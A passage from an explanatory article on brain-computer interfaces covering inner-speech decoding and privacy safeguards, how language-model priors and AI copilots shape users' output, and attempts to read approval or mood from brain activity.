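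With live predictions, people won their point in about a third of trials, down from two thirds. In about 20 percent, they pressed the button despite the red light. In about 15 percent, electrodes on the calf showed that they started to move but stopped before reaching the button. In the remaining trials, the light turned red and they didn't move. These could be cancelled movements or false alarms.

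At least some of the ambiguous trials seem to have been cancellations. In 40 percent of trials, the computer recorded its prediction without changing the light, and many of these predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the movement. When the light turned red that early, people hardly ever moved. The EEG from the ambiguous trials also showed the weakening of rhythms that accompanies preparation for movement, which was absent when the light turned red at random.

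People could cancel a movement after the readiness potential had begun, up to a point of no return about 200 milliseconds before the movement started. After that they couldn't avoid starting, though they could sometimes stop halfway. *Probing for Intentions* cites an estimate of about 130 milliseconds from an experiment that used a different method. Both figures include the time a person needs to notice a signal and react to it, so someone who changes their mind without a signal may be able to cancel slightly later. *Free Will and Neuroscience* points out that the classifier predicted whether and when people would move, but not what they would do.

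A BCI that acts early shortens the time the user has to change their mind. If it acts 500 milliseconds before the user would have moved, and the point of no return is 200 milliseconds before the movement, the user loses 300 milliseconds in which an able-bodied person could still have stopped. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* therefore warns against triggering any critical action this way. It adds that the point of no return probably varies from one movement to the next, and may be impossible to locate in any given one.

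### Imagined speech

Speech BCIs usually avoid the problem by waiting for the user to attempt to speak. But this is hard work for many users, who have to inhale several times to get through one word, and the effort can produce noises and facial expressions they dislike, according to Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech*. Imagining the words would be easier, but people also talk to themselves silently, and most of that isn't meant for anyone else.

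Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied four people with electrodes in the motor cortex. Three had ALS and one had had a stroke. Participant T15 is Casey Harrell, and participant T17 can voluntarily move only his eyes.

Participants first attempted to say seven short words, imagined saying or hearing them, read them silently, or heard them from a recording. Chance accuracy was 14.3 percent. For participant T12, a decoder identified 72.6 percent of the words when she imagined saying them and 97.9 percent when she attempted to say them aloud. For T16, accuracy was higher for words she only heard (92.1 percent) than for words she attempted to say (80.0 percent). Each word produced similar patterns of brain activity in all these conditions. The activity for imagined speech looked like a weaker version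 of that for attempted speech, about half as strong for T12.

Three participants then imagined whole sentences, which the system decoded in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the error rates were 14 percent for Harrell, 24 percent for T12 and 33 percent for T16. With 125,000 words, they ranged from 26 to 54 percent over three sessions with Harrell and T16. These rates are far higher than the few percent Harrell gets when he attempts to speak, but all three participants preferred imagining because it took less effort. Scientific American reports speeds of 120 to 150 words a minute, whereas Kunz and colleagues say only that normal conversational speed may become possible.

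Results also vary a lot between people. Wandelt, Bjånes and colleagues (2024), in *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus*, decoded eight imagined words from part of the parietal cortex. Their real-time accuracy was 79 percent for one participant and 23 percent for the other, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing.

#### What leaked

Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that participants produced without being asked. T12 memorised three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then moved a joystick in those directions. A decoder using signals from a speech area of her motor cortex identified each arrow's direction with above-chance accuracy, presumably because she was repeating the directions to herself. It couldn't do this when she memorised only one arrow or a drawing of the path. Decoding improved when the researchers told her to memorise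 the arrows in words rather than as an image. In T16 the effect was weaker and appeared only once she had started to respond.

In another task, Harrell and T16 counted shapes of a certain colour in a grid. The researchers ran the recordings through a decoder that could output only the numbers one to twenty and ignored their usual order. The decoded numbers still tended to rise during each count.

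This was far from a transcript. With the ordinary language model, which can output any word, the decoder produced an average of 2.0 number words per count for T16 and 0.45 for Harrell, although each count involved at least ten shapes. The researchers also asked both participants to think about things like a favourite film quote. The decoder produced more words for these verbal prompts than when the participants tried to clear their minds, but the text was mostly gibberish. The average of 5.8 words it produced when Harrell was trying to think of nothing could be stray thoughts or plain errors, and it's impossible to tell which from the recording.

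Alexander Huth, a BCI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that speech BCIs depend on the user turning an idea into a plan for moving the mouth. Thoughts that never become such a plan should be much harder to pick up from the devices' electrodes. But a decoder trained only on attempted speech picked up imagined sentences above chance, so an ordinary speech BCI could in principle say aloud something its user meant to keep private.

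#### The motor-intent dimension

Fortunately, attempted and imagined speech differ in more than strength. To find the difference, Kunz and colleagues mixed the two kinds of trial at random, so that slow drift in the signals couldn't explain it. They averaged the brain activity over all attempted words to get a point cₐ, and over all imagined words to get a point cᵢ. The direction from one to the other is what they call the motor-intent dimension:

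v = (cₐ − cᵢ) / ‖cₐ − cᵢ‖

Suppose each recording had only two features. Attempting "coffee" gives (2, 5) and attempting "tea" gives (−2, 5), while imagining them gives (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The averages are (0, 5) for attempts and (0, 1) for imagination, so v is (0, 1), and the second feature alone separates the two. To test how much this difference matters, the researchers removed the component along v from each recording x by calculating x − (x·v)v. In the example, this leaves first-feature values of 2, −2, 1 and −1. The sign still identifies the word, but only the size now gives any indication of whether the user was attempting it.

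The real recordings behaved similarly. A classifier rarely confused attempted words with imagined ones when the dimension was intact. Removing the dimension made it confuse them much more often, but it still identified the words about as well. The dimension was also present in T17, whose attempted and imagined speech look exactly the same from outside, so it seems to track trying to speak rather than any actual movement.

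When the smoker asks for a cigarette, his activity along this dimension would look the same whether or not he meant to smoke it. In Pacherie's terms, this activity may mark a proximal or motor intention, but it carries no information about a distal intention.

#### Two ways to keep thoughts private

Kunz and colleagues tested one safeguard for BCIs that decode attempted speech. They trained a decoder on both attempted and imagined sentences, but labeled all the imagined ones as silence. Its accuracy on attempted speech stayed about the same, and it largely stopped responding to imagined speech. They plot how often it still produced an output but don't give a percentage, and they tested it on stored recordings rather than in live use. They had also told participants which sentences to imagine, so the safeguard may work less well on spontaneous thoughts.

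The other safeguard, for BCIs that decode imagined speech on purpose, keeps the system locked until the user thinks "chitty chitty bang bang", a phrase chosen because it rarely comes up. T12 imagined 40 sentences with the phrase in front and the same 40 without it. The system correctly produced or withheld output in 79 of the 80 trials (98.75 percent). Once unlocked, it got 43 percent of words wrong, even with a 50-word vocabulary.

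Eighty trials with one person can't show that the lock would be reliable all day. Even if the system had made no mistakes on the 40 sentences without the phrase, the true rate of false unlocking could be as high as 7 percent. The language model was also set to give the phrase equal odds of being present or absent, which suited the test but not daily life. A lower prior would prevent some false unlocking, but the system would then sometimes miss the phrase when the user did think it. Thinking of the film's title song could also unlock the system by accident.

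### Reactions that aren't requests

Engineers call a related error the Midas touch problem, after the king who turned everything he touched to gold. A system has this problem if it treats a passing reaction as a command. *When Noticing Is Not a Command* (Nguyen and Mayer, 2026) discusses the problem for a cleaning robot that responds to its owner's EEG. The owner may notice a spill but not want a robot in the room, because she has guests or is resting.

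In one proposal, a cleaning robot first estimates the probability that its user has noticed something relevant. If this exceeds a threshold, the robot gives a small cue, such as a soft chime, and a second classifier estimates from the user's EEG whether they agree, refuse or are unsure. The robot cleans if the probability that they agree exceeds another threshold, and otherwise does nothing.

This is a sensible rule, but Nguyen and Mayer have not yet tested it, and they acknowledge that the two brain responses may be hard to tell apart. The confirmation is also a guess from a noisy signal. If each classifier gave a false positive 10 percent of the time and their errors were independent, only 1 percent of unwanted cleanings would get through. But the errors may well be correlated, since an owner who is annoyed by the spill may also react strongly to the chime.

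Synchron has found a signal that could instead be used to stop an action. In unpublished work, its researchers detected an error signal that appears just before a user selects the wrong option on a screen, slightly before the user is aware of the mistake. Researchers elsewhere have used error signals to train machines, but Synchron could act on this one immediately. Tom Oxley, Synchron's chief executive, told Scientific American that automatic correction would be faster but would mean acting on the user's behalf, and that the company still has to decide what to do with the finding.

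Synchron hasn't published how accurately it detects mistaken selections, and that accuracy affects how the system should respond to them. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 selections are wrong, and the detector catches 80 percent of them but also flags 10 percent of the correct ones. It would flag 40 mistakes and 95 selections the user wanted. If the system reversed them all, about seven in ten of its corrections would be wrong. If it only paused briefly and highlighted the selection, the 95 false alarms would be a minor nuisance.

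### Preparation, attempt or confirmation

A BCI that acts on preparation is the fastest, by hundreds of milliseconds in Smith's case. It is also the most likely to do something the user never decided on, and it leaves her less time to cancel. Electrodes in the parietal cortex may add further false activations. *Hierarchical and Context-Dependent Encoding of Actions* (Bougou, Gamez et al., 2025) recorded from two tetraplegic people and found that parietal neurons responded in similar ways when participants intended a hand action and when they watched one. The overlap was weak in the motor cortex. A parietal decoder might therefore play a note because its user was watching someone else play the piano.

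Waiting for an attempt loses that head start and takes more effort, but it gives much better evidence that the user wants the output now. The evidence isn't perfect, since Harrell's system produced nonsense while he dozed. It also can't distinguish a considered request from an impulsive one, although people who can speak also say things on impulse.

Confirmation gives the best fidelity if the user can confirm reliably. How much it slows speech depends on how often the system asks. At home, Harrell's average sentence takes him about 12 seconds. If he spent two more seconds approving each one before the system voiced it, he would slow from 56 to about 48 words a minute. That might be acceptable, but approving every word would not be. *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* points out that predictive text gives people a moment to reject a suggestion, while continuous speech doesn't.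 For continuous speech, it considers a separate stop command, which adds no delay when the output is right but can't take back words that listeners have already heard.

An attempt is probably the best default for speech and movement. Preparatory activity can still help if the system uses it as a prior. The system could make the next note slightly easier to trigger, then wait for Smith to try to play it. This would recover some of the speed without playing notes she hadn't attempted. Confirmation makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo, such as ordering cigarettes.

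By that standard, Smith's piano pre-empted her, but a wrong note in "Twinkle, Twinkle" harms nobody, and she may have preferred a piano that responded quickly to one that waited. To find out, the researchers could have let her play the same tune with the output delayed by a few hundred milliseconds and asked which version felt more like playing.

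## When AI completes the command, how much is still the user's?

Even when a user makes a definite attempt to speak, the recording may fit several words. Similarly, a noisy movement signal may show that a user wants to reach to the right, but not which of two cups there he wants. AI fills these gaps with information from outside the brain, such as what people usually say or which objects are on the table. This makes the interface much more useful, but part of the output then doesn't come from the user.

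### The likelier word wins

To choose a word, the assistance layer multiplies two numbers for each candidate:

score = neural evidence × prior

The neural evidence is how well the recorded activity fits the word, and the prior is how likely the word was beforehand.

Suppose the man who had resolved to quit smoking tries to say "Get me a cigarette." The neural evidence is 0.6 for "cigarette" and 0.2 for "coffee", so the signal favours the word he meant by three to one. But the language model gives "coffee" a prior of 0.9 and "cigarette" only 0.1. Multiplying evidence by prior gives "cigarette" a score of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and "coffee" a score of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If these are the only candidates, the probability of "coffee" is 0.18 / 0.24, or 75 percent, and the synthetic voice asks for coffee.

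The system is working as designed, but its nine-to-one odds come from other people's sentences. For someone who does ask for coffee nine times as often as cigarettes, "coffee" would be the right guess in three out of four such cases. If this man asks for both equally often, the same signal makes "cigarette" 75 percent likely.

Engineers can also choose how much the prior counts. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Confidence-Ordering Reversal under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding*, use a version of the rule with a weight, α:

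score = neural evidence × prior^α

When α is 0, only the signal counts, and "coffee" gets 25 percent. It ties with "cigarette" at α = 0.5, reaches 75 percent at α = 1 and 96 percent at α = 2. Developers typically pick the weight that does best on validation data, kept separate from the final test data. Zhang and Liu chose 2.7 this way for one of their priors.

The language model's prior can account for a large share of the words. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) reports that the decoder in one of the earlier speech systems made errors on 19.7 percent of speech sounds. If those errors fell at random, a four-sound word would come through intact only 0.803⁴, or 42 percent, of the time. With the language model, the system got 76 percent of words right. By this rough estimate, about a third of the words were correct only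 because the language model repaired them.

People with weaker signals depend even more on the language model. *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (2026) describes an experiment in which 13 trained musicians listened to two poems and also imagined them, while MEG measured their brains' magnetic fields from outside the head. Decoding worked best when the language model had more weight for imagined speech than for heard speech. A user who imagines words because attempting them is exhausting may therefore get more words from the language model and fewer of their own.

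### Fluent mistakes

A decoder without a language model might turn "cigarette" into sounds that don't form a word, and anyone listening would know something had gone wrong. The man can object if he notices the mistake, but his brother has no reason to doubt a well-formed sentence like "Get me a coffee."

The system's confidence may not reveal the mistake either. Zhang and Liu used software to match MEG recordings of people hearing speech to the correct audio segments. On the English dataset, with 27 participants and 1,464 candidate segments, a prior built from the preceding recordings raised accuracy from 44 to 59 percent. They then examined the cases the decoder had got wrong before they added the prior, measuring confidence as the gap between the two highest final scores.

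When the correct segment started in second or third place, the prior corrected 84 percent of the most confident quarter of cases, compared with 42 percent of the least confident quarter. When the correct segment started between 21st and 50th place, the pattern reversed, with the prior correcting only 0.55 percent of the most confident quarter and 1.37 percent of the least confident.

The reversal occurs because a correct answer that starts with a low score needs most of its boost from the prior just to reach the top, so its final lead is small. When two wrong answers both start near the top, the prior can push one far ahead of the other. In 46.6 percent of the remaining errors, the correct segment had started below 20th place.

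These participants were listening, not using a BCI to communicate, so the exact percentages won't carry over to a speech implant. The arithmetic should, because it applies to any system that combines scores this way. It also suggests keeping the neural score and the prior separate after combining them, as a remedy. When Zhang and Liu used both to decide when the system should answer, it could offer a short list of candidates for 74.5 percent of recordings instead of 56.7 percent, and 92 percent of the lists still contained the right candidate. In the smoker's case, comparing the two scores would show that the signal and the prior disagreed, and the screen could then offer "cigarette" next to "coffee".

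The mistakes mainly affect people who say unusual things. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech BCIs, warns that language models can mask weak signals and pull the output towards common phrases. This also puts rare names at risk. A lost negation could do more harm, since "I can feel my foot" and "I can't feel my foot" sound alike but a doctor would act on them very differently.

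Unlikely words also tend to matter more to the listener. In information theory, a word with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, which is 0.15 bits for "coffee" in the example and 3.3 bits for "cigarette". So the prior most heavily penalises the words from which the man's brother would learn the most.

Even the developer's description of the user can change which words the system is likely to decode. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) found that decoding improved when the language model's prompt specified that a patient was communicating. This is unsurprising, because the test sentences came from that setting. Such a prompt probably helps a patient ask for another pillow, but it may hinder him when he wants to argue about football.

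### When a chatbot drafts the reply

When a language model only corrects words, the user still decides what to say. A chatbot can take over part of that decision, as Grok does when it drafts replies for the Neuralink volunteer, who can't speak. The ethicist Nita Farahany objects that what people express shapes who they are. If Grok wrote cheerful replies for a sarcastic man, his friends would start treating him as cheerful, and over time he might become a little more so.

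The best argument for the drafts is speed. *ChatBCI* (2024) describes a P300 speller that uses a language model to suggest words. When participants made up their own sentence with it, they averaged 62 characters in about seven minutes, or roughly nine characters a minute. At that rate, a 150-character reply takes about 17 minutes, and by then the conversation has usually moved on. Without a draft, someone typing that slowly would often not reply at all, which also affects how friends see them.

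The ChatBCI test also gives Farahany's objection some support. The researchers told participants to build the sentence from words that appeared on the screen, starting with the letter H. Participants needed far fewer selections than the sentence had characters, but the suggested words limited what they could easily say.

The other part of the reply is that the volunteer chose to use Grok. People who can speak also use other people's words when they send greeting cards or hire speechwriters. Picking one of four drafts contributes only two bits of information, but that doesn't make the message someone else's. Authorship, in the sense that matters here, depends on how far an output expresses what the user meant and how far he endorses it, so he is the author of a draft that meets both conditions.

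But a user can accept a draft without fully endorsing it. *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) favours giving AI agents a larger role in BCIs, but acknowledges that users would have to keep watching for plausible mistakes and that a slow channel makes mistakes hard to correct. At nine characters a minute, replacing a 40-character sentence takes more than four minutes, so a user may well send "I'd love to see you on Sunday!" when he meant that he could put up with a short visit.

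Chen and colleagues suggest that the agent should state its confidence and ask the user when it is unsure. That would help if the confidence were reliable, which Zhang and Liu's results give some reason to doubt. Making suggestions easy to reject, for example with a "shorter and less friendly" button, would probably help more. The speed argument for AI completion also weakens as decoders improve. At 56 words a minute, Casey Harrell can say a 30-word reply himself in about half a minute.

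### Sharing the steering

For a robotic arm, the assistance layer starts with a list of possible goals, such as the cups on a table, and gives each one a probability. As the decoder's outputs arrive, the layer raises the probability of the goals they point towards. This is called goal inference, and it combines evidence with a prior, as word decoding does. The AI then helps steer the arm towards the most likely goal. Engineers call it shared autonomy when the user and AI jointly determine an action.

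Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, describe a common way to combine the two, known as policy blending:

u = (1 − a)·u_user + a·u_AI

Here u_user is the movement the decoder estimates the user wants, u_AI is the movement that would take the arm to the inferred goal, and u is the movement the arm makes. The coefficient a runs from 0, where the user has full control, to 1, where the AI does.

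Suppose a user steers straight ahead towards a glass of water at 10 centimetres per second, while the AI steers right at the same speed, towards a mug. With a = 0.25, the arm veers 18 degrees to the right. At 0.5, it veers 45 degrees and heads between the glass and the mug. At 0.75, it veers 72 degrees and moves mostly towards the mug.

The user can resist by steering left, but this gets harder as a rises. To cancel the AI's push, he has to steer against it at a / (1 − a) times its speed. That is about 3 centimetres per second when a is 0.25, 10 when it is 0.5 and 30 when it is 0.75. If the decoder's top speed is 10 centimetres per second, he can't fully cancel the push once a exceeds 0.5. At a = 1 his steering has no effect, although he may still have chosen the goal.

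When the AI has inferred the right goal, the same formula helps him, because at a = 0.75 only a quarter of the decoder's random error reaches the arm. Farhadi and colleagues explain that many systems therefore raise a as they become more confident about the goal. But this means a user has the least power to correct the arm when the system is confident about the wrong goal.

### The UCLA copilot

The best-known test of this idea with a BCI comes from Jonathan Kao's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee and colleagues (2025) paired an EEG decoder with two AI copilots, one for a computer cursor and one for a robotic arm. Three of the four participants had no motor impairment. The fourth was paralysed from the waist down and used attempted leg movements to steer.

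A neural network extracted features from the EEG, and a Kalman filter turned them into a velocity. Eye movements also produce voltages on the scalp, so the team had to make sure the decoder wasn't just detecting where people looked. During training, an instruction such as "Left Leg" could appear at any of eight places on the screen, so gaze direction couldn't predict the action. Afterwards, the researchers tried to work out the target's position from the network's internal features and did no better than chance.

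The cursor copilot was a second neural network, trained by trial and error over 1.2 million steps. Sangjoon Lee, one of the engineers, says in Hart (2025), *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis*, that the system infers intent from the surroundings, the task's dynamics, past control and the decoder's current output. In the cursor test, participants had to move the cursor to one of eight targets on a circle within 24 seconds and hold it there for half a second. The paralysed participant's target hit rate was 3.9 times as high with the copilot as without it. For the other participants it was 2.1 times as high, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*.

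In the arm task, a camera located four blocks and four crosses on a table. The user steered the hand, and the software picked up or put down a block whenever the hand came within 2.54 centimetres of the centre of an available block or cross. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that the paralysed participant moved all four blocks to their assigned crosses in about six and a half minutes. He couldn't complete the task without the copilot.

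An easier task with a single block gives a better idea of how reliable the help was. The paralysed participant succeeded in none of 32 attempts without the copilot and 10 of 32 with it, a big improvement, though he still failed about two thirds of the time. The other three participants together succeeded in 25 of 80 attempts without it and 63 with it.

The copilot was not given the participant's goal, but there were only a few possibilities. The cursor targets were always at the same eight points, apart from a return to the centre between them. The camera software searched for only two kinds of object, "small cube" and "cross". Picking one of eight targets takes three bits of information, far less than steering a cursor along a path. The arm could pick up a block that the user wanted only to nudge aside or pass over on the way to another.

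For some of the paralysed participant's attempts, the researchers tried a stricter rule that let the arm act only on the nearby object that best matched the direction and distance of his steering. Under this rule, the arm once passed over the correct block and picked up a wrong one, and twice it reached a cross but failed to put the block down on it.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer at Miguel Hernández University in Spain, points out that the study had just one patient and its tasks didn't simulate daily life. The researchers also screened out two other people with paraplegia because their attempted leg movements didn't produce clear enough EEG signals. Fernández says the AI helps without taking control away from the user, which seems right as long as the user wants something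 on the copilot's list.

### A signal that only picks the target

The UCLA participants steered throughout, whereas in *NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) the brain signal sets the goal once and the robot does the rest. The system feeds a short stretch of activity from the motor areas directly into the robot's policy, the learned rule that turns sensor data into the robot's next movement. The policy then uses camera images to reach for an object, grasp it and lift it, while the neural input stays the same.

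Li and colleagues used existing recordings from monkeys, so nobody controlled the robot live. The robot was a simulated arm facing three coloured cubes, placed in three of seven possible directions. Any of the cubes could be the target, so the camera images alone couldn't show which one to grasp.

To check that the signal determined which cube the arm went for, the researchers kept the scene and the policy the same and swapped in a recording from a different direction. With the original recordings, the arm approached the right cube in all 30 scenes and lifted it in 27. After the swap, it never lifted the original cube. In 16 scenes the new signal pointed at another cube, and the arm followed the signal in 13 and lifted nothing in the other three.

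The arm completed 81 percent of 132 grasps when the policy received the full pattern of brain activity, and 69 percent when it received only the decoded direction as a label. The arm did just as well when the researchers replaced each recording's pattern with the average pattern for its direction, which carries no information about what the monkey wanted beyond that direction. The gain probably came from a format that the policy could learn from more easily, and the monkey still contributed only one direction out of seven.

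This division of labour would spare the user a lot of effort, but the system reads the goal only once. If it misreads the goal, the robot will smoothly complete the wrong action. The user would need a separate way to stop or redirect the arm, which Li and colleagues leave for future tests with people.

### How much help do people want?

*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) compared three levels of assistance in 30 healthy adults. They worked in pairs, each controlling a robot in a simulated kitchen, and had ten minutes to get the right food and drink onto the table.

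At the lowest level, users steered the robot with their gaze and selected objects by looking at them. They chose an action by imagining a left or right movement, which the system decoded from EEG. At the middle level, they chose a place and the robot drove there itself. At the highest level, they used EEG to choose a meal and a drink, and the robot did the rest.

| Level | Pairs that succeeded | Average time to finish | Time spent giving commands |
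|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted teleoperation | 2 of 15 | 483 seconds | 250 seconds |
| Shared autonomy | 12 of 15 | 425 seconds | 143 seconds |
| Full automation | 10 of 15 | 151 seconds | 17 seconds |

Participants generally preferred full automation and found it the least work, though they wanted more feedback and a way to intervene. They tended to feel more in control with shared autonomy, but neither that difference nor the gap between 12 and 10 successful pairs was statistically significant. Shared autonomy also used the eye tracker to select objects, while full automation relied on EEG, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of automation. Douglas and colleagues say their results don't show that one level of automation is better in general.

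The EEG decoder was right only 59 percent of the time in offline tests, where guessing would give 50 percent. At that rate, a pair would get all four of its meal and drink choices right about 12 percent of the time, yet two thirds of pairs succeeded with full automation. Much of the difference probably came from users clenching their jaws to switch options when the system highlighted the wrong one. The software detected clenches with 96 percent accuracy, and there were only two options, so users could have got the right drink even if the EEG decoder's output had been random. The choice was still theirs, but they made much of it by clenching their jaws rather than through the EEG decoder.

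Healthy volunteers getting pasta in a simulation may value control less than someone who has lost it. An earlier study, *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* (2020), cites work in which users wanted more control even though high autonomy could outperform direct control through the BCI.

People may also object less to assistance when they can see what it is about to do. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), 25 people operated a robotic arm with a joystick. For a shelving task, 76 percent preferred assistance with some form of visual feedback, 8 percent preferred assistance without it, and 4 percent preferred to steer alone. For a sorting task, 64 percent preferred visual feedback, but most of them chose the simpler display. Someone who sees the arm heading for the wrong object can correct it early, which should matter even more with a BCI.

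### Replaying the same brain signal

Success rates measure the user and the AI together, so they can't show how much of an output came from the user. Researchers can separate the two by holding the neural evidence fixed and varying the assistance. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026) did this with MEG recordings of people listening to speech. With the neural scores unchanged, adding context from neighbouring recordings raised accuracy from 44 to 52 percent on one dataset and from 22 to 29 percent on another, so the gains came from the context.

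A speech BCI could do the same by storing the neural scores for each sentence and rerunning the language model at different weights. For the smoker's request, the output would change from "cigarette" to "coffee" at α = 0.5. If a sentence stays the same from α = 0 upwards, its wording comes from his brain signal.

Researchers also need to sort changes into repairs, where the assistance corrects an error, and regressions, where it spoils a sentence the decoder had right. Suppose one system repairs 15 sentences in 100 and spoils 1, while another repairs 30 and spoils 16. Both raise accuracy by 14 points, but the second overwrites 16 sentences that the user had conveyed without help. To count repairs and regressions, researchers need to know what the user meant. The sentences that Harrell has corrected or confirmed would be a good place to start.

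Replaying works less well for steering because users react to what they see. With a different value of a, the cursor would have moved differently and the user would have sent different signals. Researchers would instead have to change a at random between live attempts, without telling the user. They could also feed the copilot a recording from another attempt, much as Li and colleagues did with their robot. If the cursor still reached the assigned target far more often than one time in eight, something other than the user's signal would be guiding it.

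These tests measure influence, but authorship also requires endorsement. A user may endorse a draft he had almost no part in writing, or regret a sentence that came entirely from his own signal. Researchers could show him the assisted and unassisted versions without labels and ask which one he meant. This is harder with a chatbot, because reading a fluent draft may change what he thinks he wanted to say. He could type the gist before seeing any drafts, perhaps "tired, not today", and later check whether the reply he sent matches it. At nine characters a minute, those few words take almost two minutes, so he could do this only occasionally.

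## Can a person's values be read from brain activity?

Asking users whether they endorse an output takes time, especially when they type only nine characters a minute. A BCI that could detect endorsement from brain activity wouldn't need to ask. Researchers have decoded several signals that look related to approval, but a signal can correlate with approval and still reflect something else.

Only a person's considered judgement expresses a value. Suppose an assistant accepts a dinner invitation on a user's behalf. The user's brain activity might show that he expects to enjoy the food, is in a cheerful mood, or has noticed a wrong date in the reply, but none of this settles whether he endorses going. He may look forward to the food and still conclude, when he thinks it over, that he should have kept the evening for his daughter.

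### Expected reward

Richard Andersen's laboratory produced early evidence that electrodes can detect how much an animal wants something. In *Cognitive Control Signals for Neural Prosthetics*, Musallam, Corneil and colleagues (2004) recorded from three monkeys, mostly in the parietal cortex. A spot flashed on a screen, and the monkey had to remember the spot's position for more than a second without moving. Meanwhile, software decoded where the monkey intended to reach.

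The size of the spot indicated which of two rewards the monkey would get. Depending on the session, these were orange juice and water, a larger and a smaller drink, or an 80 percent and a 40 percent chance of a drink. A large spot meant the better reward on some days and the worse one on others, so the researchers could separate the effect of the reward from that of the spot's size.

In stored recordings, a decoder distinguished the better reward from the worse one 84.7 percent of the time (chance is 50 percent). It correctly identified both the reward and the direction, out of four, 51.2 percent of the time (chance is 12.5 percent). The neurons carried more information about the direction when the reward was better, so a BCI of this kind might work best when its user wants something badly.

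Musallam and colleagues suggested using such signals to follow the preferences and mood of patients who can't speak or move, without constantly questioning them. Going from two known rewards to a patient's preferences is a big step. The researchers argue that the signal wasn't just attention, because the neurons responded to unpleasant salt water about as they did to plain water. But they accept that it might reflect motivation. A person can be highly motivated to do something they don't value, such as answering an insulting message they later wish they had left alone.

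### Mood

Mood lasts longer than the expectation of a drink, and people can report it in words. *Mood variations decoded from multi-site intracranial human brain activity* describes a 2018 study by Maryam Shanechi, Omid Sani, Yuxiao Yang and others of seven epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could locate their seizures. Each patient filled in a mood questionnaire on a tablet about a dozen times over several days.

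For each patient, an algorithm searched for a small set of brain regions that predicted the questionnaire scores, and compressed the activity there into a few numbers. The researchers then predicted each report's score with a decoder fitted only to the other reports. They could predict mood in all seven patients, mainly from the limbic regions, which earlier imaging studies had linked to emotion.

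Other teams have found less consistent signals. Kirkby, Luongo and colleagues, in *An Amygdala-Hippocampus Subnetwork that Encodes Variation in Human Mood*, found their most common mood-related network in 13 of 21 patients. Kakusa, Gopal and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct neural temporal architectures encode rapid social expressions and sustained internal mood*, collected 336 mood reports and found that limbic activity tracked mood in only 5 of 12 patients. These studies looked at different features of the recordings, so they don't contradict the 2018 result, but they suggest that a mood decoder would need to be fitted to each person and might not work for everyone.

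Kakusa and colleagues had more success with smiles, distinguishing smiling from neutral faces with 79.5 percent accuracy using activity at the side of the brain. The pattern carried over well from one patient to another. But facial expressions didn't consistently indicate mood, and the features that identified a smile didn't predict how the patient felt.

A mood decoder suits the closed-loop stimulation Shanechi is working towards, because doctors treating depression are trying to change mood. It would be a poor way to judge an assistant's work. *Intracerebral mechanisms explaining the impact of incidental feedback on mood state* examines how feedback unrelated to a choice can shift both mood and the willingness to take risks. If a user's football team had just won, an assistant trained on the user's mood would be rewarded for whatever it did that evening.

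### Noticing an error

An error-related potential is a brief EEG response that occurs when a person perceives a mistake, whether their own or a machine's. It is an attractive training signal because, as *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) points out, people produce it automatically, without interrupting what they are doing.

In a master's thesis at Korea University, Suzie Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, used these responses to train a simulated robotic arm. The arm had to pick up a red can and carry it past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. It learned by reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. A decoder estimated the probability, p, that a stretch of EEG contained an error response,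 and the arm received a reward of

r = 1 − p

in addition to rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions. The EEG came from 12 people, and the decoder was right 70 to 90 percent of the time for most of them.

Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39 percent of attempts with the EEG reward. It never succeeded when its only feedback was a reward for finishing and a penalty for collisions. When Kim added a hand-designed reward for following a good path, it succeeded in 54 percent. Results varied a lot between runs, so the gap between 39 and 54 percent is uncertain. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) also found faster learning for nearly all of the 12 participants, including some whose error responses were hard to decode.

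But none of the 12 people in the thesis saw the simulated arm. Kim replayed EEG from an older experiment in which they had watched a different robot do unexpected things. Kim presumably needed a rule for choosing which recording to replay after each movement, and the arm could learn no more about human preferences than that rule contained. The thesis shows that a noisy error signal can train a robot, but it doesn't show that the robot learned what anyone wanted.

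The formula treats the absence of an error response as approval, so the arm gets a nearly perfect score when the user is looking out of the window. A user can also notice an error without minding it. If the assistant accepted the invitation for Saturday instead of Friday, he might notice the mistake and then realise that Saturday suits him better.

### Training machines from blood flow

A group at Tufts University has tried to get a more graded judgement from functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS). A headband shines infrared light through the forehead and measures changes in blood flow in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and evaluating. These changes lag five to seven seconds behind the brain activity that causes them.

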